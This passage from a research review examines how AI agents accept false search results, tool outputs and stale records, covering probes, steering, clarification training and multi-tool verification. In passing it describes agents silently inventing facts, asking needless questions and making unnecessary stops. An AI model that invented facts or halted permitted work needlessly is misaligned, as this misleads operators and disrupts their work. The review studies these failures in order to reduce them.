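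Reliability labels had a small effect. When Yang and colleagues marked every false search result as "low" reliability and told agents to consider the label, adoption was 70.3%, compared with 74.9% with a "high" label. Without the instruction to consider them, the labels made no significant difference. The researchers labeled only false results, so they didn't measure how much a wrongly applied "low" label would reduce accuracy. Someone also has to decide which label each source should get, and an official database would probably get a "high" label even for an entry that is years out of date.

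### A signal inside the model

A language model computes numbers called activations as it processes text. Yang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations from just after the code executor returned a result. They trained it to distinguish runs in which the model accepted a correct result from runs in which it accepted a false one. Given one run of each kind, the probe would rank them correctly at least 99% of the time in all three models tested. The activations therefore differed between correct and false results even when the model accepted both.

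The researchers then tried to use this difference to change behaviour, a technique called steering. They calculated the average difference in activations between false and correct results, and added some of it to the model's activations as it continued. These are the results for Qwen3-30B on 100 new problems:

| Strength of steering | Adopted the false result | Right answer despite a false result | Right answer with a correct result |
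|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 23% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 45% | 29% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 18% | 99% |
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 10% |

Light steering helped. Full-strength steering almost eliminated adoption, but the model also got most answers wrong or left them unfinished, even when the program's result was correct. Steering can make a model less likely to accept a number without making it better at finding the correct one.

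The other two models gained less. GPT-OSS-20B adopted fewer false results but mostly left answers unfinished instead. In Gemma-4-31B, steering at 0.25 cut the share of right answers on problems with false results from 17% to 7%, while steering at 0.5 in the opposite direction raised it to 36%. Steering along the difference that the probe detects evidently does not simply raise or lower a model's distrust.

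It might be safer to leave the model unchanged and have a separate program trigger a check whenever the probe's score is high. Nobody has tested this in the Seoul setting, and it might not work on operational data. The probe probably works because the model can roughly estimate a sum for itself. A false weight limit of 48 tonnes doesn't conflict with anything the model has calculated, so there is no reason to expect it to produce the same signal.

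### Rewarding a model for admitting that a fact is missing

Another group of methods trains models to recognise when they lack the information to answer. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, call theirs ACA-RL. It rewards five kinds of response differently. For the truck in the first section, suppose someone asks whether a 30-tonne truck may cross a bridge and doesn't give the bridge's limit:

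| Response | Kind | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the bridge's limit?" | Asks for the missing fact | 1.0 |
| "Yes, if the limit is at least 30 tonnes." | Answers conditionally | 0.6 |
| "I can't tell from this information." | Abstains | 0.3 |
| "Assuming a limit of 48 tonnes, yes." | States an assumption | −0.3 |
| "Yes." | Silently invents a fact | −1.0 |

Training of this kind needs many problems with a known gap. Tong and colleagues made 120,000 by damaging complete ones:

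1. A language model splits a solvable problem into its background, conditions and question, and draws a graph of how the conditions lead to the answer.
2. Using the graph, it picks a condition that the answer depends on, then removes it or makes it too vague to use.
3. It rewrites the problem so that the gap isn't obvious, and records what is missing.
4. An automatic filter discards problems that are still solvable. The filter agreed with human experts on 93.0% of a sample of 556.

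About 30% of the problems in the training mixture were incomplete, and the test used 274 other incomplete problems that people had checked. Qwen3-8B scored 22.8 before this training. Ordinary training on solvable problems lowered the score to 8.7, while ACA-RL raised it to 51.7 and a simpler method that rewards "I don't know" raised it to 48.7. The drop after ordinary training may help explain why agents answer even when information is missing, since that training rewards only definite answers.

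The gain over "I don't know" training was larger for Qwen3-14B, at almost 8 points. However, the researchers scored the test with the same response ranking they had used as the reward, which favours their method.

After ACA-RL, the smaller model was somewhat worse at complete problems. It scored 91.5% on school mathematics, against 93.9% after ordinary training, and 53.7 against 56.0 on a university science test, though its score on a broader test did not fall. In a shorter training run, raising the share of incomplete problems in the training data from 30% to 50% improved the score on incomplete problems from 43.8 to 53.2 but lowered the school mathematics score from 90.1% to 82.1%.

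The method also covers only a single turn of text. A model earns the full reward for writing a good question, but an operational agent would also have to choose whom to ask, look up the answer and act on the reply.

### Learning which questions help

In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B for conversations in which a simulated user replies. The user wants to book a hotel, train or restaurant but makes ambiguous requests. The model earned one reward for marking its reasoning and its question in the required format, and another for the quality of the question, which a second model judged on points such as relevance and clarity. Completing the booking earned no direct reward.

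Success still rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation fell from 8.1 turns to 5.8. The reward-based method may not matter much, because DPO on the same kind of data reached 45.7%. Acikgoz and colleagues had about 25,000 training dialogues, so the weak DPO results in Seoul may be partly due to training on only 327 pairs. The tasks also differ, because an ambiguous request at least contains a visible sign that something is unclear.

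SpeakRL has no penalty for needless questions, and Acikgoz and colleagues warn that a model could learn to ask too many. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, address this in a method called CIGAsk, which rewards a question according to how much the reply helps. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the user's reply and without it:

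information gain = ln P(correct answer, with the reply) − ln P(correct answer, without it)

In their example, a user asks about a company's tax losses in a table that covers two years. Suppose the frozen copy gives the correct figure a probability of 20%. If the model asks "Could you provide more context?", the user repeats the request, so the probability stays at 20% and the gain is zero. If the model asks which year the user means and the probability rises to 60%, the gain is ln 3, or about 1.1. The copy has to stay frozen because a model that scores its own questions changes the scoring as it learns. Performance fell sharply when the researchers let the model score its own questions.

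A second reward trains the model to ask for clarification only when a question is ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for querying an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for failing to query one or for querying a clear one. On questions about financial tables, the trained 7-billion-parameter model queried 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones. Only about 16% of the questions in that dataset are ambiguous, so in every 1,000 questions the model would query about 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones. About three fifths of its queries would be unnecessary, which is tolerable in a chat but might not be in a control room.

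An agent can also decide whether to ask without any extra training. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that lists what the user might want, simulates the likely replies to a question, and estimates how much those replies would improve its action. It asks only if the estimated improvement outweighs a penalty for asking. In a household planning task, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask, which satisfied 44%. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions when given more reasoning effort.

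### Why a false record is harder than an incomplete request

These methods for asking questions all deal with requests that leave something out. If the truck's table lists a limit of 48 tonnes, nothing is missing and the question has one answer. A model trained with ACA-RL would correctly calculate that 30 is less than 48 and approve the crossing.

CIGAsk penalizes questions about clear requests, and a request backed by a complete but false table looks clear. Training a model in when to ask could therefore make it less likely to check whether 48 is right.

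Missing data can be just as hard to notice, as with the empty list of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line. ACA-RL's training problems are different because each one leaves out something needed to answer its question.

The simulated users in these experiments know exactly what they want, so their replies settle the question. But when an operator asks the control room about a bridge, the person who answers may be reading from the same table the operator used.

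The cost-benefit calculation that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use could in principle cover false records, but their assistant accounts only for uncertainty about the user's wishes. It would also need to estimate the chance that a record is wrong. An agent that sets this chance at zero will calculate that checking the record is worthless, however easy the check is.

### Requiring a second route to the same fact

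A different approach is to build the checks into the system around the model. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) does this for configuration drift, where a cloud system gradually diverges from the files that specify it. For instance, an engineer may open a network port during an emergency and forget to close it or record the change.

RIVA uses two AI agents. A verifier picks a property from the specification, such as whether a server should be reachable, and a tool agent runs a command to test it. The verifier cannot reach a conclusion until the shared record holds results from a set number of different tools, normally two. For example, the tool agent might get a program's logs through the usual log tool and also by reading the files directly on the machine. The idea is that different tools are unlikely to fail in the same way, which holds only if they don't depend on the same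 faulty component.

The researchers compared RIVA with a standard single agent on a set of simulated cloud faults, then disabled one monitoring tool at a time:

| System | Success, all tools working | Success, log tool faulty | Success, metrics tool faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one tool per property | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two tools | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
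| RIVA, three tools | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a faulty tool, the single agent had an average success rate of 27.3%, compared with 50.0% for RIVA with two tools. But the faulty tools returned empty text instead of wrong values, so the test is weak evidence of how RIVA would handle convincing false data. The faults also barely hurt the single agent, and RIVA did better with a broken tool than with all of them working, which suggests a lot of random variation.

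RIVA's improvement appears to come from checking each property with a second tool. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of it to dividing the work between two agents, but RIVA with one tool per property has the same two agents and does no better than the single agent. Requiring a third check failed completely, because the simulated system rarely offered three different ways to test the same property and the agents kept searching until they ran out of steps. A practical version would have to report lower confidence when it can't find enough ways to test a property.

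RIVA also treats the specification as correct. If an engineer had written a wrong limit into the file, RIVA could show that the live system didn't match it, but a person would still have to work out whether to change the file or the system.

### Outdated memories and documentation

Some of the newest work addresses stale data directly, mostly by changing what the agent receives. An agent that keeps notes between sessions can store several versions of the same fact. In *StaleBench* (2026), a standard memory search ranked the outdated version first 53% of the time, because both versions matched the question about equally well. Sorting the best matches by date is an easy fix, provided the newest entry is correct.

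An agent may find the newer fact and still fail to use it. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which later information invalidated an earlier memory without explicitly contradicting it. Models that recognised a memory as outdated didn't always apply the update, and questions that assumed the old fact was still true often misled them. Resolving the conflict when the new information was saved, before any questions were asked, improved the results substantially.

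*Experience Rot* (2026) is closer to operations. Its agents had notes on how to use a service that had since changed. Labelling the notes with the service's version did little. Attaching the current documentation to each request helped only if it covered the service's change. Making the agents read back the result of every change they made worked even when the documentation was incomplete, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. This check is useful because the evidence comes from the service itself, but it happens after the action. It therefore suits actions the agent can correct, such as a database entry, but not those it can't undo, such as a thruster firing.

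Kaynar and colleagues reduced confident wrong answers by adding a second model that compared the agent's work with the tools' actual outputs and instructed the agent to correct any discrepancies. This catches an agent that ignores or invents data, but not a false output that the agent reports faithfully, unless the second model has another source to check against.

### What training on false records would require

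Training can teach models to ask about gaps in a request, and with enough examples this makes them more successful at simple tasks. Training has barely made them less likely to accept false search results. None of these experiments used false operational records, such as a wrong weight limit or outdated control parameters, that the agent could check by finding independent evidence. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) is part of a move towards training agents in unreliable environments, but noise that varies between readings is easier to average out than a wrong value that stays the same.

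A suitable training set would pair each record with a second source the agent could check, such as a photograph of the sign at the bridge. In some cases the record would be wrong or the sign out of date. In others, both would contain the same error, so that the model doesn't learn to treat agreement as proof. The reward should depend on what the agent does, because models that write down their doubts often go ahead anyway.

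Most of the training records should also be correct. Half of the GRPO examples in Seoul contained false results, a far higher share than an agent should meet in service. Suppose a clue is ten times as likely to appear in a false record as in a true one. If half the training records are false, a record with that clue is wrong 91% of the time. If only 1 record in 1,000 is wrong in service, a record with the same clue is wrong about 1% of the time. An agent that had learned the 91% figure would stop for many good records, causing the kind of disruption seen in the British air traffic failure. The reward therefore has to penalize unnecessary stops as well as accidents.

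Tests after training should use kinds of error that the training left out. A model trained on cases with wrong bridge limits may learn to check bridge limits but still upload a thruster table with six wrong signs. The models in these training experiments had at most 31 billion parameters and are much less capable than the strongest current systems, which may generalise better. Developers could check this fairly easily by giving those systems, with and without the training, reconstructed records from past accidents and counting how often they look for the evidence that was available at the time.
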